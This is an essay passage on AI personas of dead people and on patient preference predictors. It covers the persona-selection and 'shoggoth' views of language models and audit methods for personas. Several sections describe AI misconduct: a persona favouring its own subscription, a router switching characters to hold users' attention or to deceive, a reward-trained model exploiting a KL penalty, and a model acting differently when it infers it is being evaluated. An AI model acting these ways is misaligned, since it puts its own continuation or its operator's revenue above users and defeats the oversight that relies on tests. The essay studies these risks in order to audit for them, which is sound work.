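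It seems reasonable, then, to judge a persona's stakes by its behaviour. Anna could test hers by asking it for advice on two bills, one for her broadband and one for the subscription that keeps the persona running. She tells it that a competitor offers each service at the same quality for £10 a month less. If the persona recommends switching broadband but finds reasons to keep itself, it is putting its own continuation ahead of her money. She wouldn't know why from this test, because the persona might be reproducing how Anna would feel about being replaced, or the company that sells the subscription might have trained it to retain customers.

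## Whom does the system behind the persona serve?

Anna's test with the two bills could show that her persona favours its own subscription, but not why. Finding the reason requires distinguishing the host system from the character it produces, because the two could have different goals and only the character is supposed to be Anna.

### One model, many characters

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. To continue a quarrel or a love letter well, it has to represent what the people involved believe and want. In a 2022 online essay, the pseudonymous writer janus described such a model as a simulator that can run many different characters. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) restates janus's claim that a model whose only objective is prediction can simulate characters with any goals. For example, a model continuing an adventure story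 gives the hero enemies. This is bad for him, but the model does it because such stories have enemies, not to help or harm him.

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described what chatbots do as role play. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, presents a more recent version of the idea. It proposes that a model learns a huge repertoire of characters from its first round of training, and that later training, which rewards helpful and accurate answers, mostly selects and refines one of them. This character, "the Assistant", is the one people normally talk to when they use a chatbot.

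Some odd experimental results fit this account. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code that nobody had asked for, it also began to express a desire to harm people. According to Marks and colleagues, the training raised the probability of every character who would write such code, including malicious ones. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code, since a helpful character would then write it too. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to write that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

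Fine-tuning a model on Ruth's messages could have similar effects. The model might pick up her turns of phrase and also the opinions that usually go with them, even opinions she didn't hold.

A company can also tell an ordinary chatbot to answer as Ruth, in which case the Assistant may be playing Ruth. Marks and colleagues compare an Assistant that plays a character unfaithfully to an actor who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. An Assistant playing Ruth might have her suggest that her children consult a financial adviser, which is good advice but would come from the Assistant, not from Ruth.

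### Does the model have goals of its own?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether understanding the character is enough to predict what the whole system will do. They describe several possibilities, including one that AI researchers call the "shoggoth", after a monster from horror fiction.

| View | Where the goals are | What it would mean for Ruth's persona |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only in the characters, which the model runs as a neutral engine | Getting the character right would be enough |
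| Router | Partly in a simple mechanism that picks which character appears | Every reply could come from a plausible Ruth, picked for someone else's purposes |
| Actor | In a humanlike character who plays the persona | The actor's habits or aims could colour what Ruth seems to say |
| Narrative | In the story that the model is continuing | Ruth could change because the plot seems to call for it |
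| Shoggoth | In the model itself, whose goals may be quite unlike a person's | The persona could serve unknown ends, and the model could drop the role |

The router matters most for a company that sells conversations. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a system to keep users engaged. The system could learn to switch characters until it finds one who holds the user's attention, even if none of the characters is trying to do so. Ruth wrote cheerful, anxious and lonely messages. If the lonely Ruth kept her children talking longest, a router might switch to her whenever they were about to leave. Anyone who checked each reply separately against the archive would find nothing wrong, because Ruth could have written each of them.

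A system could also deceive people this way without any character lying. In Marks and colleagues' example, a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 instead of having a knowledgeable character lie.

Some evidence counts against a hidden agent with plans of its own. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. They expect training to reuse characters the model has already learned, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals. But they think much heavier training after the first round could produce goals that belong to no character, and they don't consider the current evidence decisive.

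### Predicting a person is a different task from being her

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that a system which predicts a person well will think as she does, because predicting her words can be harder than writing them. Whatever she writes next is automatically what she would write, but a model in training has to assign that word a high probability before seeing it. Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the right word. For example, anyone can make up a string of nonsense words, but a listener would need to know a great deal about the speaker to give the correct last word a 20% chance after hearing the others.

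Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict his mistakes and perform them on stage, without being as error-prone as he is. Writers on AI now call her the "alien actress". *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes her learning to predict every drunk in a bar. She wouldn't get drunk by doing this, and her predictions would get worse if she did. People often predict someone's anger by imagining being angry themselves, which works because human brains are alike, but a language model doesn't start with a human brain to use as a template.

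In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth explains the difference by the amount of computation required. One run of a perfect simulation of Ruth would produce a reply she might give. But if she would give a particular reply only once in a million runs, estimating that reply's probability by simulation would take millions of runs. Training a system to predict her may therefore favour something cleverer than a simulation of her.

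One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's essay shows only that the training task is prediction, while its title makes a claim about what the trained system is. Yudkowsky agreed with another reader's more modest interpretation, that the task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. This makes it plausible that a host system could know things about Ruth that she didn't know herself, but it doesn't show that the system has goals that conflict with hers.

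*No, really, it predicts next tokens*, a forum post, replies in effect that a human actress has a life outside the theatre, whereas the system behind the model's persona exists only to play roles and is fully committed to each one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is also hopeful. It argues that predictive models are the easiest known case in which to make a system's real goal match its training goal, because prediction is such a simple objective.

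Even if that is right, the system's goal would be accuracy, not Ruth's welfare. A pure predictor would help or harm Ruth depending on which continuation of the text was most likely, just as it does with the hero of the adventure story.

### Why imitation might still be safe

Cohen and Hutter begin their case for the safety of imitation by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be an obviously poor imitation of one. Most of the arguments they answer therefore involve some part of the imitator taking over the rest.

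According to one argument, a system that predicts well must sometimes decide what to think about, and the part that makes those decisions might seize computers and power stations to make its predictions more accurate. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would need to understand only how its choices affect the calculation it belongs to. None of its past choices had any visible effect on the outside world before the calculation ended. The simplest theory that fits its experience would therefore be that its choices don't affect the outside world, so it would have no reason to seize anything.

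*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises the worry that a competent imitator of human planners would need a planner inside it. In reply to arguments of this kind, Cohen and Hutter distinguish working out a plan from carrying it out. To imitate a factory manager, the system may have to work out which emails would get computers built, but the computers won't be built unless somebody sends the emails.

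They also consider a hidden planner that imitates people well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. They argue that some other part of the system would have to do the actual imitating, and the planner would only approve the results. Since approving results takes so little ability ("A rock could do that"), training would tend to replace the planner with something simpler. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

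These replies are fairly convincing about extinction, but a persona could leave humanity unharmed and still talk Ruth's children out of cancelling a subscription. They also concern systems trained only to imitate, but most commercial chatbots have had further training.

### What happens when developers add a reward

In much of that further training, developers reward a model for certain replies and penalise it for moving too far from the original predictive model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, find that this penalty gives less protection than it seems to. The usual measure of distance is:

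KL(π‖β) = Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the rewarded system takes action a, and β(a) is the probability that the imitator takes it. Suppose Ruth would never have begged her children not to end a conversation. Her archive can't completely rule it out, so the imitator gives such a plea a 1% chance. A company then rewards longer conversations, and the chance rises to 50%. The distance from the imitator is:

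0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61

A large enough reward would outweigh this penalty. The developer can measure the distance only from the imitator, not from Ruth herself. Her own chance of begging is zero, so the distance from her would be infinite.

New situations make the problem worse. Before the flood, an ideal imitator has to consider many theories of Ruth, including one in which she behaves as usual until the cellar floods and then does whatever earns the most reward. If this twist adds Δ bits of code to an ordinary theory, the twisted theory has at least 2^−Δ times the ordinary one's weight, because both fit everything she did before the flood. The penalty for acting on the twisted theory from then on is at most about Δ bits. If Δ = 20, the total penalty over the persona's whole future is at most about 20 bits, whether the archive contains a thousand messages or a million.

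This result concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model with rewards. They found that it exploited the same weakness, with results they call bad but not catastrophic.

Their solution is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though no practical version exists yet. Anna could answer her persona's questions, but Ruth can't, so Ruth's persona would have to admit that it doesn't know. A company that charges for conversation may not want to sell a persona that does this.

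### The trouble with rewarding resemblance

Dropping the reward and training only for imitation may produce a useless system. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano grants that a perfect copycat would never do anything its user wouldn't do, which would rule out most disasters. But real machines can't copy people perfectly. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over exactly as the person does, so its closest imitation may be to knock them over every time.

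By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Its behaviour would then match the person's 5% of the time, whereas a slow success would never match, because the person never stacks the blocks slowly. But the person who trained the robot would want it to stack the blocks slowly rather than fail.

Ruth might have answered a hard question about the house by thinking for three days and remembering something her husband once said. A persona may be unable to do that but very good at changing the subject the way she did. If training rewarded only resemblance, the persona could learn to be evasive, though her children would prefer a careful answer in a style she never used. A model can also be too capable for its role. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues, which found that models can't play characters who perform worse than the models do.

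Christiano suggests instead training the system to maximise an objective, such as the goals inferred from the person's behaviour or a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. But if relatives rate a persona of Ruth after her death, it may learn to behave as they wish she had.

### Signs of the host in the persona

Studies of digital twins have found a pull towards default answers. The host can also affect a persona's values from the first reply. Ye and colleagues cite Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), who found that more than half of personas given a set of values fail from the outset to express them. They also cite Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who found that personas drift over long conversations unless developers train them for consistency across many turns.

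This training should help in a long conversation, where a reply can seem fine by itself but contradict something the persona said an hour earlier. But if a persona starts out with the wrong values, training it to be consistent could make those values persist, and would remove the contradictions that might have alerted the family. A builder should check the persona's values against those of the person it imitates before trying to stabilise them.

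The Assistant's preferences can also affect text that the model writes in a human's voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose which task to set: a harmless probability problem for heads, or planning how to poison a city's water supply for tails. When the model had to continue the message with the result of the toss, it gave "heads" an 88% probability and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions with different tasks, it gave higher probabilities to the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the same model before its later training typically stayed near 50%.

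Marks and colleagues call one possible explanation "persona leakage", meaning that the Assistant's traits show up in other characters. The experiment shows that writing in someone else's voice doesn't remove the Assistant's preferences. It used tasks that the Assistant especially likes or dislikes, though, so it doesn't show that a model would tilt Ruth's opinion of a house.

Refusals can carry over in the same way. When Marks and colleagues gave the model the opening of a document about making anthrax, with no chat formatting, it always changed the subject. A persona of a retired quarry blaster might avoid questions about explosives, though the man himself would have discussed them all evening. The refusal may be justified, but his grandchildren should know that it comes from the system, or they may think he was ashamed of his work. The friend who noticed that Wellyanto's persona never answered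 an insult spotted a similar mismatch, though a stranger would have missed it.

According to Marks and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that emotional conversations can move a model away from its usual Assistant character. Conversations with a simulated dead parent are likely to be emotional, so a persona that passes a test on neutral topics may behave differently with the bereaved.

### A gentler mother

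Users can change a persona too, sometimes on purpose. In *Should AI be allowed to resurrect the dead?*, Muldoon describes a Chinese content creator in her mid-twenties whom he calls Roro. Her mother had died of cancer. Their relationship had been difficult, and in Roro's childhood her mother's care was often closely followed by criticism. Roro wrote about her grief on the social media platform Xiaohongshu, and the operators of Xingye, a service for creating AI characters, invited her to make a public chatbot of her mother.

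Roro wrote down the important events of her mother's life and described how her mother behaved. The system then generated replies, which she could keep adjusting. As she worked, she began to reinterpret their past and changed parts of the story, making the simulated mother gentler and more attentive than the real one. She named the chatbot Xia and let her followers talk to it. When a friend told her that her mother would be proud, she broke down, and she found the experience healing.

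The chatbot served Roro well, by her own account. It could have been more faithful to her mother, but that alone doesn't make it a betrayal. Her mother may have wished she had been less critical. If so, the gentler persona acts on a desire she endorsed but often failed to follow. But she may have thought a good mother shows care through criticism, in which case making the persona gentler removed something she valued. Whether she would have wanted a chatbot at all is a separate question.

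What people use the persona for also matters. Roro knows what she changed, so for her Xia can work like a letter or a play in which her mother finally says the right thing. Her followers never knew her mother and probably rely on Xia for comfort rather than facts about the mother. A brother or sister who met Xia online could feel that Roro had rewritten their mother without asking.

A change made for comfort seems to betray the original person when it misleads people about her views on something that mattered to her, and they rely on it. Ruth's persona could leave out her sarcasm without much harm. But if it replaced "never sell" with "do whatever makes you happy", it would mislead her children into thinking she had withdrawn her request, even if they felt better and made the right decision.

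But a persona's manner can be hard to separate from its content. If Ruth rarely praised anyone, her approval meant something. A persona that praises everything would make its approval of the sale worthless as evidence of what she would have thought, even if it never misstated a fact. A company could reduce the problem by recording every change a user makes to the persona and showing the record to anyone else who talks to it.

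### What the company wants

Some distortion happens without anyone trying to improve the original. The American company You, Only Virtual builds each chatbot from conversations between the person who died and one living friend or relative, so it reproduces the dead person as that friend or relative knew them. If Ruth told Anna about her money worries but talked to her son about how much she loved the house, two such chatbots might give them opposite advice. Each could accurately reflect one relationship but leave out part of Ruth's view.

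Muldoon reports that the company's chief executive, Justin Harrison, thinks a chatbot can't be an authentic version of someone unless it keeps up with the times. That is reasonable, because Ruth would have learned about the flood. But Ruth could have gone down to the cellar to see the damage herself, whereas her persona would learn about it from her children, who might describe it in a way that favours what they already want to do.

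Muldoon points out that a company's incentive to keep families talking to the chatbot can be bad for mourners. It may also be bad for the person the chatbot imitates, who might have hated to see her son pay every month to talk to it. Advertising would add another conflict of interest. If a damp-proofing firm paid for a mention, Ruth's children would hear the advertisement in their mother's voice.

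Rules that protect users address only part of this problem. According to Muldoon, Xingye was one of the main reasons China's internet regulator proposed regulations to reduce emotional harm from humanlike AI services. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that rules on such services were coming into force. But a persona can misrepresent a dead person without upsetting anyone, and users are less likely to complain the more pleasant the misrepresentation is.

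### How to test whose side the system is on

An operator could start by publishing the instructions it gives the host system. Ruth's children could then see whether the company had told her persona to discourage cancellations. Published instructions don't show what the system learned in training, but its answers to questions about them give some evidence. Marks and colleagues distinguish a system that says it can't disclose its instructions from one that falsely denies knowing them. They predict that training a model to give the false denial will make its character more willing to lie in general. If the company trains Ruth's persona to deny having any instructions, it may therefore also make the persona less honest about the house.

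Tests that change the operator's incentives can show more. Suppose an auditor asks Ruth's persona 400 times whether her children should sell, and in half the conversations the company's instructions mention that it earns a commission on a sale. If the persona recommends selling in 120 of those 200 conversations and only 90 of the other 200, the commission is probably affecting its advice. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in a thousand.

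The auditor should also keep the company's incentives fixed and change Ruth's recorded wishes. For example, the auditor could edit a copy of her archive so that she says she is tired of the house and hopes the family will sell. Her persona's advice should then change. If the system ignored both the commission and the edited archive, the company's incentives wouldn't affect its advice, but it wouldn't be serving Ruth either.

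A system can give useful answers while making little use of information about the person it represents. Ye and colleagues had a model predict how much two people would like each other. When they replaced one person's profile with a stranger's, the model kept most of its accuracy. A family that saw only good predictions from a persona of their mother might assume that they came from information about her.

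Both tests could mislead, because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents saying that it adds certain notes to its code only during evaluations. The model then did so, including when it inferred on its own that it was being evaluated. The auditor should therefore make the test conversations look like ordinary ones and compare them with records of real use. Testing the model before and after the company's own training would also help, because a reward for longer conversations can change the model's behavior without appearing in any instruction.

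Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and strengthening such a pattern makes the trait appear in the model's replies. An auditor could check whether the sycophancy pattern becomes stronger when one of Ruth's children mentions cancelling. Marks and colleagues caution that current methods may mostly find the patterns that are easiest to interpret, and there is no known pattern for acting on Ruth's values.

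Someone also has to ask for these checks. Anna can demand them for her own persona, or stop using it. Ruth's children can ask on their mother's behalf, but they are also the customers, and a gentler, more agreeable Ruth would please them. Ruth's sister might be a better choice, since she remembers Ruth well and has no reason to want the conversations to continue.

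## How can we know what someone would want who can no longer be asked?

Even a persona that served only Ruth's interests could be wrong about her, and she isn't there to correct it. Hospitals have the same problem with patients who are unconscious or too confused to decide. Researchers have measured how often relatives and computer programs guess such patients' wishes correctly, although the questions in these studies are narrower than those a family might ask a persona.

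### Choosing as the patient would

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Doctors revived her, but lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on tube feeding. Her husband and parents disagreed strongly about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

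S had left no *advance directive*, a document in which people say what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Most people never write one, and a directive may not cover the situation that arises. One that refuses "life support", for example, might leave doctors unsure whether to give a week of antibiotics. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes patients more likely to receive care that fits their goals.

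Without a usable directive, doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a relative. The surrogate is supposed to use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. This can differ from what the surrogate would want in her place, and from what would be best for her. According to Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, courts have put substituted judgment ahead of the patient's best interests when both standards are available.

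### How often relatives guess right

Researchers test surrogates' predictions on patients who can still answer. The patient says what she would want in an imagined scenario, and her surrogate separately predicts her answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine. A few months later, she is unlikely to wake up, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

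*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates correctly predicted what treatment the patient would want 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

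How good 68% is depends on how much patients differ. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls surrogates no more reliable than chance, which is too harsh if chance means tossing a coin. But suppose 75% of patients would refuse a treatment. Surrogates who knew nothing about individual patients and said "refuse" for a random 75% of them would be right 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If they said "refuse" for everyone, they would be right 75% of the time.

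Studies of dementia and other cognitive impairment give similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% between surrogates and patients, with a range from 33% to 100%. Two of the small studies it lists suggest that discussion can help. In one, with 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better if they had listened to the patient discuss her values with a member of the research team. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, notes that discussion seems only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, so a husband might become more confident without predicting any better.

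Patients' inconsistency also limits how accurately anyone can predict their choices. In *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, Kim (2014) puts the reliability of people's preferences about future medical decisions at 60 to 80%, and argues that nobody can validate a predictor beyond that limit. As with digital twins, a predictor that identifies a patient's settled view could do a little better. If she departs from that view only at random, and her yes-or-no answers agree with each other 60% of the time, the predictor can be right at most about 72% of the time. With 80% agreement, the maximum is about 89%. Relatives' 68% accuracy is fairly close to the lower of these two limits.

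### Predicting from people like her

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. Surveys suggested that most Americans would refuse life-saving treatment if it would leave them permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate, but that many would accept it for even a 1% chance of keeping those abilities. The rule therefore predicted that every patient would want treatment if that chance was at least 1% and refuse it otherwise.

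In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both scores exceed 68%, probably because many of these scenarios were easier, involving familiar situations such as coma. The researchers also had to decide how the rule should treat scenarios that called recovery "unlikely" without giving numbers.

So people who knew the patient well did no better than a rule that treats everyone alike, though they may have made different mistakes. The rule is wrong about anyone with unusual wishes, such as a woman who wants every treatment because of her religion, which her husband would probably know about.

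Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into the *patient preference predictor* in *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions* (2014). A large survey would ask people what treatment they would want in various situations, and a statistical model would link their answers to their characteristics. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists age, education, marital status and religious affiliation among these characteristics. Doctors could then enter an unconscious patient's details to estimate how likely she was to want a treatment.

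Critics objected that such a prediction uses the wrong kind of evidence, even if it is more accurate than a relative's guess. A devout woman might refuse a feeding tube because of her faith, while the predictor gets her choice right because she is 70 and went to university, without using any of her own reasons.

### A predictor for one patient

Earp and colleagues proposed the *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4, in response. It would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about one patient, such as her medical records, emails and conversations with doctors. She could also answer questions about imagined treatments, or play games in which she has to trade, for example, a longer life for less pain. The P4 would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to reach the decision, and how strongly she would feel about each. Even if most young women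 would refuse tube feeding in S's situation, her own writing might suggest that she would want it.

The largest test so far, reported in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) by Starke and colleagues, used simpler machine-learning methods and survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland. One model used demographic details, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. Each predicted whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the sample and tested them on the rest. All three models predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

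That is promising, but it concerns one question in one country, and to judge 70.6% fairly we also need to know the score for always giving the more common answer. The participants' answers may also have been a poor guide to what they wanted. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, who used the Swiss part of the same survey, point out that people often know little about how many patients survive CPR. If a woman wants CPR only because she overestimates her chances, even a perfect prediction of her answer would repeat her mistake.

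Tests of language-model versions have been much smaller. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, describes a system that learns from imagined scenarios how someone weighs longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. The system then suggests treatments in new scenarios. The page reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. But this agreement would be weaker evidence if participants had already seen the prototype's suggestions than if it had predicted their choices without their knowledge.

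An August 2026 preprint on a system called P4-DT reports 81.7% accuracy, based on only 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. If each patient had supplied one answer and the system had been right about ten of the twelve, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 98%. Several answers from each patient would narrow that range, but by less than the same number of answers from different people would.

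Earp and colleagues also cite the 85% accuracy of Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations, and say that a P4 with about that accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is the simulations' raw accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, whereas the surrogates' 68% is raw accuracy. If patients repeat their answers about treatment 80% of the time, dividing the surrogates' 68% by 80% also gives 85%.

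### Clues, guesses and quotations

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, takes up Sharadin's objection that writing text like a patient's is a different task from predicting her medical choices. Marchegiani thinks a P4 can do both only if the patient's writing already shows what she would want. In that case, her family would do better to read the writing itself, because fine-tuning loses information about whom she was addressing, when she wrote, and whether she was joking.

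If her writing contains nothing relevant, a P4 will still produce a prediction, using patterns from the model's general training. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Its prediction for a patient with those habits might be right, but it would be based on other people's preferences while appearing to be based on her own.

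Marchegiani instead proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which searches the patient's records and quotes relevant passages with their dates and sources. It sorts the passages into those for and against the treatment, and leaves the relatives and doctors to interpret them.

This reduces the risk of invented wishes, but Marchegiani's argument works best when the evidence is either clear or absent, and many patients will probably leave a lot of weak clues instead. Suppose a patient made ten remarks about independence, each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse a ventilator as from someone who would accept one. Her husband could learn little from any one remark, but if the remarks were independent of one another, together they would multiply the odds of refusal by about 58 (1.5¹⁰).

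Real remarks overlap, since a woman may write to five friends about the same bad week in hospital. Her tired husband might be worse than a predictor at combining the evidence, but better at noticing that all five messages describe one week. A hospital could consult both and show each prediction alongside the passages that support it.

A predictor can also be unstable. Sharadin points out that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as its politeness, can change a model's answer. Earp and colleagues reply that testing may identify more reliable prompts, and that wording affects people's answers too. A hospital could at least ask the same question in several ways and trust the prediction less if the answers differ.

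### A correct prediction is not consent

Even a perfect prediction would not be the patient's own decision. A bank can't charge a customer interest on a loan just because it correctly predicted that she would accept it. Starke and Jox, who later worked on the Swiss prototype, argued that respecting a patient means applying her personal reasoning, which surrogates can understand because they know her and her history.

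However, a husband's guess isn't the patient's decision either. Knowing her reasons would give him an advantage if it helped him apply them to new situations, but the accuracy studies give little sign that it usually does. The objection is more convincing as a warning against treating any prediction, human or artificial, as the patient's consent.

She may also care who decides. If she would rather leave the choice to her husband even if he gets it wrong, a hospital that overrules him with a more accurate prediction goes against her wishes. Earp and colleagues hoped that a P4 could predict preferences of this kind too, in which case it might predict that she wouldn't want anyone to use it.

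In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues compare the P4 with present practice, in which relatives are often wrong about what the patient would want and some patients have no relatives to ask. They would usually let the family decide whether to use it, unless the patient was known to want it, and would keep the family and doctors responsible for the treatment decision. Bioethics Today raises the concern that a medical team might feel bound by the prediction anyway, even if the patient's children think the treatment no longer fits who their mother was.

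Another critic, Schwan, had asked whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one most consistent with her values. In the same reply, Earp and colleagues chose her values. Someone whose terror of needles would have made her refuse an injection may still have wanted the medicine. Their answer seems right, but a P4 that discounted her fear would score lower on most tests, as would a digital twin that did the same.

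### Why nobody can confirm the answer

Earp and colleagues give four reasons why it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to show that a prediction about an incapacitated patient was correct:

1. There may be no record of what she wanted, or of how she thought about the question, before she lost capacity.
2. She can't confirm the answer now. Doctors should still ask about her present attitudes as far as she can express them, because these may offer clues and may matter in their own right.
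3. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, or if she never regains capacity, she can't tell them afterwards whether they chose as she would have wished.
4. If she does recover, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. Illness or treatment may have changed her so much that it is doubtful, in some cases, whether she is the same person.

These problems apply to a husband's judgement as much as to a computer's. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods on competent people who answer questions about hypothetical illnesses. Researchers could also use earlier records to predict the wishes of people close to losing capacity, then compare the predictions with what those patients said shortly before losing it and, if they recovered, afterwards.

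Such tests can show which method best predicts competent people's answers, and hospitals have no better evidence. But someone who imagines being on a ventilator while she is well may answer differently once she can't breathe. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' end-of-life preferences are stable but that about 30% change unpredictably. Suppose a system predicts yes-or-no answers with 80% accuracy, and 30% of patients would have changed their answers by the time of the real decision. If its mistakes are unrelated to who changes, it will still score 80% on the test but match only 62% of the later answers (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3).

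Testing people after they recover has a different bias, because only survivors can answer. Some may have been saved by a treatment they once said they would refuse, and they may judge it more kindly than those who died would have. If a patient's answers before and after her illness differ, researchers also have to decide which one the system should have predicted.

### Margo's earlier and later wishes

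The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered this problem in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her had described how she read mystery novels without seeming to keep her place, painted the same picture again and again, and was strikingly happy. Dworkin supposed that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's. He asked what others should do if she then caught an illness such as pneumonia, which antibiotics could cure.

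Dworkin separated *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a picture or avoiding pain, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole go well. He thought Margo could still enjoy experiences but could no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so the view she had formed earlier still applied. He saw autonomy as the right to shape one's life according to one's own character, a right Margo had used when she signed. He accepted that there might be other good reasons to treat her pneumonia, but held that treatment would violate her autonomy.

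Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 that such documents deserve less weight. People who sign them often know little about living with dementia, and they can't revise the decision after finding out. Many people also live day to day and have no strong views on how their last years should fit with the rest of their lives. Dresser raised the possibility that after her memory loss, Margo might no longer be the same person who signed. Even if she was the same person, she was enjoying the life that the antibiotics would save.

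The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned part of Dworkin's view in 1999. She argued that many people with dementia can still value things, even if they need help to act on those values. If so, a patient who says she wants to go on living may be expressing a conviction, and others shouldn't treat it as just a passing mood.

A persona built from old messages follows Dworkin's view by default, giving a person's earlier wishes priority over their present ones. Suppose Ruth had lived, developed dementia and settled happily into a care home that her family could afford only by selling the house. Her persona would still say "never sell", and it might sound more like the mother her children remembered than Ruth herself did. But if they followed its advice, she would have to leave a place she liked.

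Dresser's argument seems stronger in that situation, because keeping to the earlier wish would make the living woman unhappy. Dworkin's seems stronger when keeping to the wish would not make her unhappy, for example if Ruth had promised her books to a former pupil and now took no interest in them. In both cases, the family should not let the persona answer a question that Ruth can still answer herself, such as whether she likes her room.

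### Three readings of one question

Ruth has died, so her earlier wishes no longer have to be weighed against her present comfort, though philosophers disagree about whether those wishes still bind anyone. Her children may ask the persona, "What would she want?" without noticing that the question can mean at least three things.

| Reading | What it assumes | What it implies for the house |
|---|---|---|
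| What she last wanted | Her wishes and knowledge as they were when she died | Keep it, as she told the interviewer, unless her doubts mean she had no settled wish |
| What she would want given today's facts | Her values as they were when she died, and knowledge of the flood, the savings and the offer | Unclear, because she never said whether the house was worth most of the savings |
| What she would have come to want had she lived | Another year of life, in which her values could change | Depends on what that year would have been like |

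Ruth's children might never find out what she last wanted, but the question is about her past, so better evidence would help, such as a letter written in her last month. If she kept changing her mind until she died, she may have had no settled wish.

Substituted judgment normally means working out what the patient would want given today's facts, because a surrogate has to apply her values to an illness she may never have considered. For Ruth, this means imagining that she knows about the flood but is otherwise the woman she was. There is a definite answer if she cared much more about her grandchildren's security than about the house, or the reverse, but there may be none if she had never settled how the two compared.

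Of the ways to read the question, imagining that Ruth had gone on living gives the least stable answer. In another year, she might have recovered from her husband's death and lost interest in the house, or become frail and clung to it more. She might also have cleared the drain that caused the flood. The facts about her when she died may not settle which of these things would have happened.

Philosophers discuss a similar puzzle about the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would they both have been French or both Italian? In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis considered the possible worlds where the two men share a country, and looked at those most like the real world. Both men are French in some of these and Italian in others, so he counted "they would have been French" and "they would have been Italian" as false. Robert Stalnaker's theory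 makes each claim neither true nor false. On either account, "Ruth would have sold the house" may be no more true than "Ruth would have kept it".

Suppose a persona simulates Ruth's missing year 100 times, and she sells the house in 60 of the simulations. If it tells her children there is a 60% chance she would have sold, they may wrongly think there is a hidden fact and the persona is fairly close to finding it. More of Ruth's letters might improve the simulations, but the split could stay at 60 to 40, because it comes from differences between possible years as well as from ignorance about Ruth.

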